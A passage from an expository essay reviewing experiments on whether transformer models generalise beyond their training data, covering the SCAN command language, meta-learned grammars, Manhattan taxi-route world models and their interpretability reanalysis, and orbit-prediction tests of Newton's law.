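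At random points, the experimenters replaced each model's next operation with an arbitrary one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, and a careful solver would just subtract the 5 again. With 30% of the steps replaced, the model that wrote out its equations solved 190 problems, and the one that didn't solved 428. The first model sometimes made a mistake in the altered equation and then reasoned faithfully from that mistake. The second largely ignored its own working, so the changes did it less harm. In this experiment, the model that reasoned was more easily disrupted, the reverse of what the usual contrast between reasoning and pattern matching would suggest.

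Ordinary reasoning models also seem to work locally. Nadgir and colleagues restricted two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to the question and a window of their most recent tokens, about a tenth as long as their usual working. Both models kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on school arithmetic problems and 80% on competition mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%.

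This answers part of the first version of the claim. Bender, Gebru and colleagues may be right that a language model stitches together pieces it has seen, but if those pieces are valid steps, a new arrangement of them can solve a new problem. Mathematicians' proofs are also new arrangements of known steps. The paper also suggests where Kambhampati's objection still applies. He distinguishes between knowing the available actions and assembling them into a plan, and says assembly is hard because one sub-goal can interfere with another. When sub-goals interfere, the right next step depends on much more than the last few lines, unless the solver keeps writing down the state of the whole problem. The Pennsylvania models fell back on pattern recognition under those conditions.

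The result is fairly limited. The models can combine familiar steps in new ways, but they cannot use a step that never occurred in training. In the algebra task, the training examples had at most 12 operations, and accuracy dropped markedly on longer problems. The promise about short solutions therefore held on the artificial boards but much less well on the equations. The most telling experiment disguised the boards with a fixed code that swapped tokens according to their position. Cracking the code would have revealed the same simple structure, but the transformers did not crack it and needed as many examples as the bulkier disguised version required. In that respect they behaved just as the critics say, learning the visible structure and missing the one beneath it.

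### What the claim predicts

If predictive models only reuse patterns, their performance should fall when a problem's surface changes but its logic stays the same. Kambhampati's renamed blocks are the model for such a test. A fall alone is weak evidence for the claim, because people also answer by resemblance when a question looks familiar. It is more informative when compared with the results of people who face the same change. Steady performance is stronger evidence against the claim, provided the changed version was not also in the training data. Such tests bear less on LeCun's version of the claim, because he expects the lasting gap to appear in the physical world and could accept a model's success with symbols without giving up his view.

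On this view, the system should also fail to detect when an input is unlike its training data. The straight line returns 2.8 at *x* = 3 just as it returns 0.33 at *x* = 0.5, with nothing to distinguish the guess from the good estimate. Training rewards accurate predictions on the training distribution and does not penalize misplaced confidence elsewhere. A model might still become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but that would be an accidental side effect.

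If the claim is right, experience of a new situation should also not help a model handle it. This prediction is the most distinctive because it follows directly from Chollet and Watson's picture of a static database, and because most definitions of intelligence put so much weight on learning from experience. Nobody doubts that engineers can retrain a model to handle a situation it failed in. A system that started badly on an unfamiliar task and improved as it went along, with its parameters frozen and no outside help, would be harder to reconcile with the claim.

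## A made-up command language: failure on new combinations, and training that cures it

A person who learns what "to dax" means can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice", even without having heard the two words together. This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that there is no reason to expect it of neural networks. A mind that builds the thought "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" out of separate parts can swap Ann and Bill to think "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". A network need not represent the parts separately, so it could handle one sentence and fail on the other. Thirty years of experiments gave mixed results.

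### "Jump", but not "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument on a made-up command language called SCAN. Its 13 words combine into 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks to read a command and write out the actions. These networks take in a sentence one word at a time and dominated machine translation before transformers did. Lake and Baroni tested 180 variants of them on several splits of the commands into training and test sets.

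| Commands held back from training | Correct on those commands, best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the training set contained "jump" only by itself, paired with the single action JUMP, and the experimenters repeated that example until it made up about a tenth of the training. The set also contained "walk", "walk twice", "run twice", "look twice" and thousands of longer commands with those three verbs. The network therefore had ample evidence of what "jump" means and that "twice" means doing something two times. The correct output for "jump twice" was JUMP JUMP, but the network almost never got such commands right.

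The network did much better on "turn left" because the action of turning left occurs throughout the training set, in commands such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". The network's internal representations also showed little connection between "jump" and the other verbs. On a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, while the closest representation to "jump" was "run", at 0.15.

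Arguably the training data gave the network no reason to combine "jump" with other words. The three other verbs combined with everything, while "jump" appeared only alone, which fits the rule "never combine *jump*" just as well as the intended rule. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to the networks memorising biases that really were in the data. Lake and Baroni had anticipated this objection and added a few combined commands with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, which should be enough for a person, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

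These networks could generalise, though. Trained on a random 4% of all commands, about 840 of them, one network got roughly 93% of the rest right by recombining pieces that had appeared many times in its training. Its mistakes were strange. For example, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

SCAN gave the networks no way to decline a command, so it could not show whether they would have flagged an unfamiliar one. But for almost every error, the network gave its own wrong sequence a higher probability than the right one, so a more thorough search for the most likely answer would not have helped. On the long commands, the networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When the experimenters gave the best network the number of actions to produce, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

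Dessì and Baroni found in 2019 that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, did better than recurrent ones. But *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional networks' errors were still unsystematic.

### A language that changes every time

As one remedy, the SCAN paper had suggested training a network on many learning problems governed by similar rules. Lake and Baroni tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). They used an ordinary transformer with only 1.4 million parameters and changed what it trained on. A program generated 100,000 small grammars, each with four nonsense words for colours and three for operations on the words next to them. The network received 14 worked examples from one grammar and a new instruction, which it had to answer with the correct row of coloured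 circles. It then moved on to another grammar, in which "dax" might mean something else.

The test grammar was one that the network had not trained on. These are seven of the 14 examples in one version of it:

| Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| blicket wif | pink pink pink |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red |
| blicket kiki fep | red pink |

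"Wif" triples the colour before it, "zup" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what is on its left and right. Other examples show that "kiki" applies last. In the instruction "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif", the part before "kiki" gives green red green and the part after it gives yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" then swaps the two, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green. None of the examples combines "gazzer" with anything, uses three operations together, or has an answer this long.

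Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people recruited online, with the words and colours shuffled for each person. To compare the network with the participants, the researchers sampled its answers from the probabilities it assigned.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one colour per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
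| Share of errors on the swapping word that left the order unswapped | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match is less impressive because Lake and Baroni trained the network to imitate human accuracy as well as human mistakes. They measured how often people made certain kinds of error, then replaced the correct answer with such an error in about a fifth of the training cases. The network didn't need these errors to work out the grammar. When it always gave its most likely answer, the best of ten runs scored 100%, and Lake and Baroni report an average of 92.9%. A version trained only on correct answers averaged 93.6%. The same kind of transformer, trained in the usual way on just the 14 examples, scored zero.

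The method also fixed the old failure on SCAN. During training, Lake and Baroni kept shuffling which word went with which action, so that "jump" might mean walking in one round and looking in the next. For the test, they restored the real meanings and included "jump" with its action among the examples in the input. The error rate on combinations with "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. The shuffling made "jump" interchangeable with the other verbs, which the original training data had not established, and it put the word into combinations such as "jump twice", although with a changing meaning.

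Shuffling words did not help with longer sentences or new sentence structures. The error rate was 100% on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training. It was also 100% on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical form.

### How prediction can produce a learner

The 2023 network's parameters did not change during the test. Everything it learned about the new grammar came from the examples in its input, so this is a small and unusually clear case of in-context learning.

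Training adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers as probable as possible, given the examples and the instruction, across all the grammars. An adjustment that fixes "dax" as yellow helps in the grammars where "dax" is yellow but makes the answers worse in all the others, so its effect cancels out over many rounds. An adjustment that makes the network look up "dax" among the examples and use the colour given there helps in every grammar. The network therefore learns a procedure for working out meanings from the input, rather than the meanings themselves. Lake and Baroni informally checked the importance of the examples by pretraining a network on the same 100,000 grammars without examples in the input, then fine-tuning it on the 14 examples from the test. Its accuracy did not improve.

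Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, connect this with large language models. These models also predict sequences drawn from very varied material, though nobody trains them on invented grammars. A report may define an abbreviation on its first page and use it for the next thirty, and a model that picks up the definition will predict those pages better. Irie and Lake think this helps explain how language models can learn from a few examples.

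### How many tasks it takes

The explanation implies that the variety of training grammars matters. With only a handful, a network could memorise them all and use the examples only to identify which one it was facing. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a network needs before it learns new tasks from examples instead of relying on memorised ones. They used tasks simple enough for the ideal answers to be calculated.

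Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, **w**. The transformer received up to 16 pairs of inputs and outputs that followed

$$y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$$

and had to predict the next output. Two strategies are possible, and a version with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose every training task had a weight of either 1 or 3, and a new task has a weight of 5. The examples are *x* = 1 with *y* = 5, and *x* = 2 with *y* = 10. A predictor that chooses among the stored tasks will settle on 3, the nearer one, and predict 9 at *x* = 3. A predictor that fits a line to the examples, with a slight pull towards zero to allow for noise, estimates a weight of about 4.8 and predicts 14.3. The true value is 15. More examples would bring the second predictor closer to 15 and leave the first one at 9.

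Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different training tasks while keeping the total amount of training fixed. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, excellent on the tasks it had trained on and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like the second. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra training on the same tasks made the transformer rely more on the stored tasks if their number was below this point, but made it more general if their number was above it, where it came close to the best possible score on new tasks.

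Oddly, memorising would still have given a lower training error at that point, so the networks ended up with a method slightly worse at the job they were trained for and much better at new tasks. The training tasks had not simply filled the space of possible tasks. When the researchers doubled the number of weights in each task, the threshold roughly doubled, whereas that space grows exponentially with the number of weights. But every "new" task was still a linear relationship with weights drawn from the same bell curve as before, so the experiment did not test how the transformer would handle a curved relationship.

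### The boundary moves up a level

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, looked for that limit in the 2023 network, using the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the test grammar but changed the word for "repeat three times" to mean some other number of repetitions. All the rules in training had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat something two to eight times, less reliably as the number rose, but it could not learn to repeat it nine times, or once. The length of the answer might explain the failure at nine, but not the failure at one, where the answer is just the original colour. They also trained a new network without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably learn "four times" even though its training had included three and five.

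The network also failed on some instructions well within the familiar range. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 random instructions in the original test grammar and ran each with every pairing of words and colours. The network was perfect on 51, inconsistent on 24 and always wrong on 25. For one instruction, its accuracy was 62% when it had to generalise to green and 16% when it had to generalise to yellow, although the colour should make no difference.

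Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how new the grammars were by comparing their underlying rules and ignoring the arbitrary names and colours. Of the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation, 179 used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. Memory could explain much of the network's success on those. It can't explain all of it, because Lake and Baroni also tested 26 individual rules that had never occurred in training, and the network applied them with over 99% accuracy. But those rules were new arrangements of the same elements, all within the limit of eight.

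The objection is that training on changing grammars only shifts the limit from new sentences to new kinds of grammar. Lake and Baroni more or less concede this, writing that the method works when a new grammar resembles those in training but will not help a standard network generalize beyond them. Still, a network that works out a new grammar from 14 examples, with its parameters frozen, is doing more than retrieving stored answers, and if it is matching patterns, they are patterns in how grammars work.

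They reply that people practise too. Small children lack the adult skill of combining meanings, and this skill changes in important ways between infancy and pre-school. Mathematics and logic take years of schooling. The adults in the experiment had used language for decades, so it would be unfair to treat them as starting from nothing.

That is right, but the two kinds of practice differ. The network trained on 100,000 grammars of the type it would be tested on, and went through the whole set 50 times. The participants finished in 23 minutes on average, and their earlier practice came from ordinary life, where people rarely deal with rows of coloured circles. Chollet's measure divides skill by relevant knowledge and experience, and by that measure the network's result is much less impressive than theirs. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody gave the 25 participants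 the harder variants. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would manage "four times" after seeing "three times" and "five times", and they are probably right, but they did not run that experiment.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why a mind that can think one of two related thoughts can always think the other, and a network that merely behaves well does not explain this, however high its score. The objection matters for a theory of the human mind, but much less to someone who only needs the new commands carried out.

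### Where language models stand

Language models get varied training examples from text, but in 2023 that variety was not enough for this task. Lake and Baroni gave the coloured-circle puzzle to GPT-4, which averaged 58% when the examples were ordered from shortest to longest and 14% when the same examples were in random order. Those scores are three years old, so they are weak evidence about present models. A high score on SCAN would be hard to interpret now, because its commands and answers have long been public.

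Recent work treats the problem as reduced but not solved. Part of the remaining weakness comes from how developers train the models. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Fine-tuning made the models rely on combinations that were frequent in training, while reinforcement learning did better on new ones, especially complex ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models and more data lead to success on unseen combinations when training covers enough of the possibilities, but also evidence that coverage alone is not always enough.

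Models still struggle with problems longer than those they trained on, as they did with SCAN. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, by Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), describes current models as unreliable at solving new problems by composing familiar ones. They trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. By itself, the model often did very well on the short versions, but little of that success carried over to the longer ones.

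It did carry over when they trained the model inside a harness that keeps the long document out of the model's input. The model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces, passes each piece to a fresh call of the model, and combines the results. If the task is to label thousands of questions by type, each call handles a small batch, and a document eight times as long just needs more calls. Each call gets a familiar kind of input, although the whole task is new. The same strategy transferred from labelling questions to labelling spam.

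In one sense this supports Marcus, since ordinary program code does the combining that the network did badly alone. But the network wrote the code, and it learned in training which way of dividing the work succeeds. The approach depends on the task being divisible into pieces that the model can already handle.

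## Taxi routes in Manhattan: a route predictor meets detours

A made-up grammar is small enough for 14 examples to determine, whereas learning a city's streets means learning thousands of separate facts. A driver who has learned them can find a way around a closed road anywhere in the city. In 2024, researchers at Harvard, MIT and Cornell trained transformers on routes through Manhattan to find out whether the networks would form a map of the streets, and concluded that they had not. In September 2026, a second group examined the inside of one of the same networks and found a map.

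### Routes without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, where a street is a stretch from one intersection to the next. Each street has one of eight compass directions. New York's taxi records give only the start and end of each ride, so the researchers generated the turns themselves, in three ways:

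- Shortest paths: the shortest route between the two ends of each real ride, 2.9 million routes in all.
- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest routes after random delays on every street, as if from traffic, under 50 different patterns of delay. This gave 31 million routes.
- Random walks: 91 million aimless wanders of up to 100 moves from random starting points, with the place where each wander stopped as its destination.

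Each training example consists of an origin, a destination, a list of directions (such as "N NW E") and an end marker. The researchers trained a separate transformer from scratch on each set to predict the next item. The shortest-path model had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

The three models produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time when given pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data. The shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible in 97% of cases, although nobody had given the model a map or a method for finding short routes. Almost every turn the models predicted was legal. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, correctly identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

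### Why a legal turn proves little

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect-4 to show that legal moves can be weak evidence that a program keeps track of the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with room is a legal choice. Suppose a program picks columns at random, with no information about the board. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column has 1,001 possible heights, from 0 to 1,000 discs, and is an illegal choice only when it is full. The share of possible boards with no full column is therefore (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, and on all of those boards any column the program picks is legal.

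The difference between two boards may take many moves to show. If two boards are identical except that column 3 holds 10 discs on one and 11 on the other, both allow the same next moves. The shortest sequence of moves that separates them is 990 more discs in column 3, which fit on the board with 10 but not on the board with 11.

Blind guessing works less well in Manhattan, where the average intersection has about two exits among eight compass directions. A program that guessed would often be wrong, so a score near 100% requires real information about the streets. But a model could get most turns right from local regularities, such as long runs of similar blocks, and still confuse places where the streets differ further on.

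### Same corner, different corner

Vafa and colleagues' two tests therefore compare whole continuations. The tests follow from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states. For a taxi ride, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both, so a model with a coherent map should allow them after either route. The researchers generate 30 continuations after the first route, then check the probability the model gives each of those turns after the second. If any turn has a probability below 1%, the pair fails.

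The distinction test takes two routes that end in different states, where some continuations are legal after only one of the routes. Recall is the share of those continuations that the model also allows after only that route. Precision is the share of continuations allowed by the model after only one route that are also legal on the real map after only that route.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection named by probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
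|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn, so its inconsistencies show up only further along the route.

The test behind the random-walk model's 50% compression score is stricter than it looks. Each pair is checked on 30 continuations of 50 turns, or 1,500 turns in all, and one miss fails the pair. If misses were independent, a model that was inconsistent on one turn in 2,000 would fail about half the pairs. The score also depends on the cutoff. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised the random-walk model's compression score to 79% and left its distinction scores near-perfect. The shortest-path models did badly on at least one of the tests at every cutoff.

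### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They fixed the intersections in their true places and collected 6,400 routes from the model. The drawing program used real streets wherever a route was legal. When a turn matched no street, the program added a false one, choosing the end point that allowed it to follow the longest stretch of the remaining route. The random-walk model's map contained streets whose directions contradicted their labels and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. As a check, the researchers drew another map from correct routes that they had corrupted at random at the model's own error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan.

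The detour experiment tested whether the model could reroute, as every driver has to. At each turn, with a set probability, the experimenters replaced the model's choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached within 100 moves. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid.

| Training routes | No forced turns | 1% forced | 10% forced | 50% forced | 75% forced |
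|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The standard errors reach 5 percentage points, so only the large differences are meaningful. A typical shortest path in this data has just under 40 turns, so at a 1% detour rate about a third of rides contain a forced turn. Success fell by 30 points, so a single detour must have caused most of those rides to fail.

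The training data covered every street in these rides, but the shortest-path model's data never included a taxi that had left the shortest path to its destination. The random-walk model had trained on many unusual approaches to every corner, and it rerouted almost perfectly until half the turns were forced. It did worse when the experimenters forced the legal turn it rated least likely. With 75% of turns forced this way, 51% of its rides were valid.

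The variety of the routes seems to explain the gap, as the variety of tasks did in the experiments on in-context learning. The noisy shortest-path model had the same size and design as the random-walk model and processed more training data, about 8.4 billion items against 4.7 billion, counting repeats. Its performance still collapsed, as the smaller shortest-path model's did, so the quantity of training doesn't explain the gap.

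Two transformers that play the board game Othello show a similar contrast. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and finished 5% of games legally when a tenth of its moves were replaced at random. The one trained on artificially generated games scored 98% on compression and finished 97% of games legally under the same test. Championship games, like shortest paths, cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

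### A map inside the network

A driver may take a wrong turn because his map is wrong or because he is mistaken about where he is on a correct map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that behaviour alone cannot distinguish these causes. The drawing program turned every mistake about location into a false street. The check with corrupted routes does not rule out location mistakes as the cause, because it placed errors at random, whereas a model that has lost track of its position goes wrong in particular places.

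The researchers examined the internal activity of the 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model. Each of its 48 layers represents the ride so far as 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, the researchers averaged those numbers over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction characteristic of that intersection. They then checked which direction best matched the network's activity on new rides. At layer 18, this method correctly identified 99.6% of the intersections on at least 90% of visits.

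A location may be readable from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use it, so the researchers tested this by editing the activity. When the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted the direction for that intersection and added the direction for another. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but they required different turns. If the network relied on this representation, its next turn should be correct for the false location. This happened in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit and 8% when the researchers inserted the directions of random intersections.

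The network also represented the streets. A simple classifier could use the network's state and a proposed turn to name the next intersection 89% of the time, even for starting points left out when fitting the classifier. The representation of an intersection determined which turns the network treated as legal there, and this set of turns was exactly right for 99.4% of intersections.

A separate part of the activity, which Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass, encodes the bearing of the destination, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed this part, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the taxi wandered. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%.

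The most surprising edit shortened the network's routes. This network had trained only on aimless walks, and its routes to destinations 10 to 25 moves away were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary. Pushing its activity along a single direction cut that to 1.26 times, though the share of rides that ended at the goal fell from 95% to 89%. The network already contained most of what it needed to find short routes, even though its training data had never favored them.

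### How the model gets lost

The trouble begins because the predictor has more intersection directions than dimensions. The researchers found 4,516 directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, which is called superposition. As a result, activity that represents one intersection partly represents others.

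Suppose the directions for two intersections overlap by two thirds, which is about the average for an intersection and its nearest neighbour in this space. If the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 360, the wrong one registers 240, and noise must make up a difference of more than 120 for the wrong one to score higher. If the signal weakens to 180, the wrong one registers 120, and the difference falls to 60.

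Most such slips do no harm, because the network places intersections with the same legal turns close together. Mistaking one for another then still yields a legal turn, and the record of recent positions usually puts the location right a few moves later. (Vafa's group had reported the same kind of grouping as a weakness, in the 2025 paper in which it also studied planetary orbits.)

The signal is weakest when a taxi has already made many moves and its destination is still far away. Random walks double back on themselves, so the destination was typically only 9 moves from the start in training, compared with 32 in the routes used to reconstruct the map. Moments when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of all moments in ordinary rides. In the researchers' own rerun of the map routes, such moments made up 5.4% of the total and accounted for 57% of the departures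 from the street network. The rides in that rerun still reached the destination 81% of the time, and 8.5% of them included an illegal move.

Beckmann and colleagues reran the harsher version of the test on 10,000 rides, forcing the least likely legal turn three times out of four. The model reached the goal and stopped there on 63.6% of the rides, made an illegal move on 25.6%, and stopped somewhere else on 10.7%. No single forced turn disturbed the model's representation of position more than the model's own turns did. But the least likely turn almost always leads away from the destination, so repeated forcing produced long, improbable routes that were still far from the goal.

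If interference causes the illegal moves, removing it should prevent them. For the map routes, the researchers edited the network just before each illegal move, clearing the stray activity and leaving the signal for the true corner. Depending on the type of failure, this removed between 63% and 90% of the probability on illegal moves. Strengthening the true signal also helped. In the detour test, random edits of the same size removed at most 9%. They then reinforced the correct position after every move for whole rides:

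| | Unedited | Position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Map routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that succeeded | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 52% | 69% |

This is good evidence for the diagnosis but much weaker evidence for a fix, because the experimenters tracked the taxi's true position themselves and fed it to the model. Even with that help, more than a quarter of the detour rides failed, so either the edit restores the position imperfectly or something else also goes wrong.

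In the reanalysis, the compression score for this network also seems mostly to measure how hard the rest of the ride is, though the test had been presented as a measure of whether the model treats two routes to one corner alike. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes to a shared intersection, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network's activity after both routes pointed to the correct intersection. The failures arose later, as the network continued the ride from there. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, compression fell from 98% for the nearest destinations to 17% for the farthest.

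### What the reanalysis overturns

The 2024 conclusion about this model's knowledge no longer stands. The model had an accurate map and used it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model trained to predict only stitches together sequences from its data. It failed because it could not access that knowledge in conditions that its training had hardly covered.

The rides that went wrong in 2024 still go wrong in 2026. A correct map does not help the passenger if the model loses track of its position on it. The system also gave users no warning they could act on, because it outputs only turns and an end marker. The weakening position signal could in principle serve as a warning, but only to someone able to access and interpret the network's internal activity. In about one in six of the failures on map routes, activity that promotes stopping was also high, and stopping is the closest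 the model can come to giving up.

The finding does not extend to the other two models, which had trained on routes closer to sensible driving. The same method could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. The streets were mostly unreadable too, although both models had a working goal compass. A model with a sense of direction and little else could do well on ordinary trips but fail after one wrong turn. A trained probe could still name the shortest-path model's position 92% of the time, in line with the 2024 result, but editing the network along the directions the probe relied on rarely moved the taxi. The network contained information about its position but made little use of it in the form the probe read.

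The detailed account of interference comes from one network, one city and one kind of training route. The researchers applied their main measurements to four other models, but they traced the failures step by step only in this network. Every question about a street grid also has a known answer, so researchers can tell a correct internal map from a wrong one. This is rarely possible for the subjects people ask chatbots about.

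### Changing what the model has to predict

An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier item whenever it makes a prediction, so nothing in its training obliges it to keep a compact running record of where the taxi is. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add that obligation. Alongside the transformer they train a small second network on the task

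$$(\mathbf{h}_t,\; x_{t+1}) \;\longmapsto\; \mathbf{h}_{t+1}$$

where **h** is the transformer's final internal state after each item and *x* is the next item. In taxi terms, the state at one corner plus the instruction "east" has to be enough to predict the state at the next corner. That can only work if the state already holds everything about the ride so far that matters for what follows, and the researchers prove that it must if both the next item and the next state are predicted perfectly. The second network is not needed once training is over.

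They trained the model on the random walks and tested it with random detours at 75% of turns. In the test, 95% of rides were valid, compared with 85% for ordinary next-turn training, and compression was 71% rather than 65%. But a simpler method, training the model to predict several future turns at once, also produced 95% valid rides with detours.

Ordinary training also scored higher than the 74% of 2024. Teoh and colleagues went through the data six times instead of once, used a narrower network with 88 million parameters, and tested on easier trips of at most 50 moves, where the original allowed 100. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the released models on the harsher detour test, the new objective scored 78.5% and ordinary training 77.5%. The new objective did cut the share of moves at which the network's representation pointed to the wrong corner from 0.56% to 0.24%, so it seems to help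 the network track the taxi's location without improving results much on the hardest rides.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried a related change on the shortest-path data, where there was far more room for improvement. Their model predicts up to eight turns ahead, and an extra penalty ties those predictions to the internal states that the true route produces. They added the penalty because predicting far ahead without it encouraged shortcuts through streets that do not exist. With 1% of turns forced, success rose from 69% to 73%. Compression rose from 11% to 14%, but precision on the distinction test fell from 36% to 29%. A larger model trained on random walks with the ordinary objective had succeeded 99% of the time at the same rate of detours.

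## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Unlike Manhattan's streets, which a model has to learn one by one, planetary orbits all follow from one short law. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets travel in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between masses that also explains tides and falling objects, which Kepler's rule does not. In 2025, some of the researchers who ran the taxi study tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law. It predicted the orbits almost perfectly but got the force badly wrong.

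### Accurate positions, meaningless forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest, which gave 20 billion tokens. They divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bins. On new solar systems, its R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet stays where it is.

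Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a star of mass *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

*G* is a constant, and at twice the distance the force is a quarter as strong. The researchers fine-tuned the network to output the force on the eight planets of our own solar system, and supplied the true answer at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on five random samples of its predictions. These are two of the five results:

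| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Network, first sample | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| Network, second sample | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |

The second formula does not contain the distance, and neither do two of the other three. If *m*₁ is in solar masses, the second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet in the simulations, since none has more than a thousandth of the sun's mass. After fine-tuning, the network outputs a force but no measure of confidence, so nothing in its output indicated these problems.

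The formulas are good evidence that the network did not compute Newton's law, but poor evidence that it computed anything resembling them. Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but that reading is too strong. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one pool of test systems, so the network did not change between them. More likely, its predictions followed no short formula, and the search fitted chance features of each sample.

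As a check, the researchers gave a very simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities. It copied the forces from the two most similar known cases, and symbolic regression on its output recovered Newton's law all five times. But this learner had the advantage of being given each planet's mass, which the transformer could hardly work out from positions because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. The researchers partly made up for that by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses visibly affect the motion. Its formula was *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

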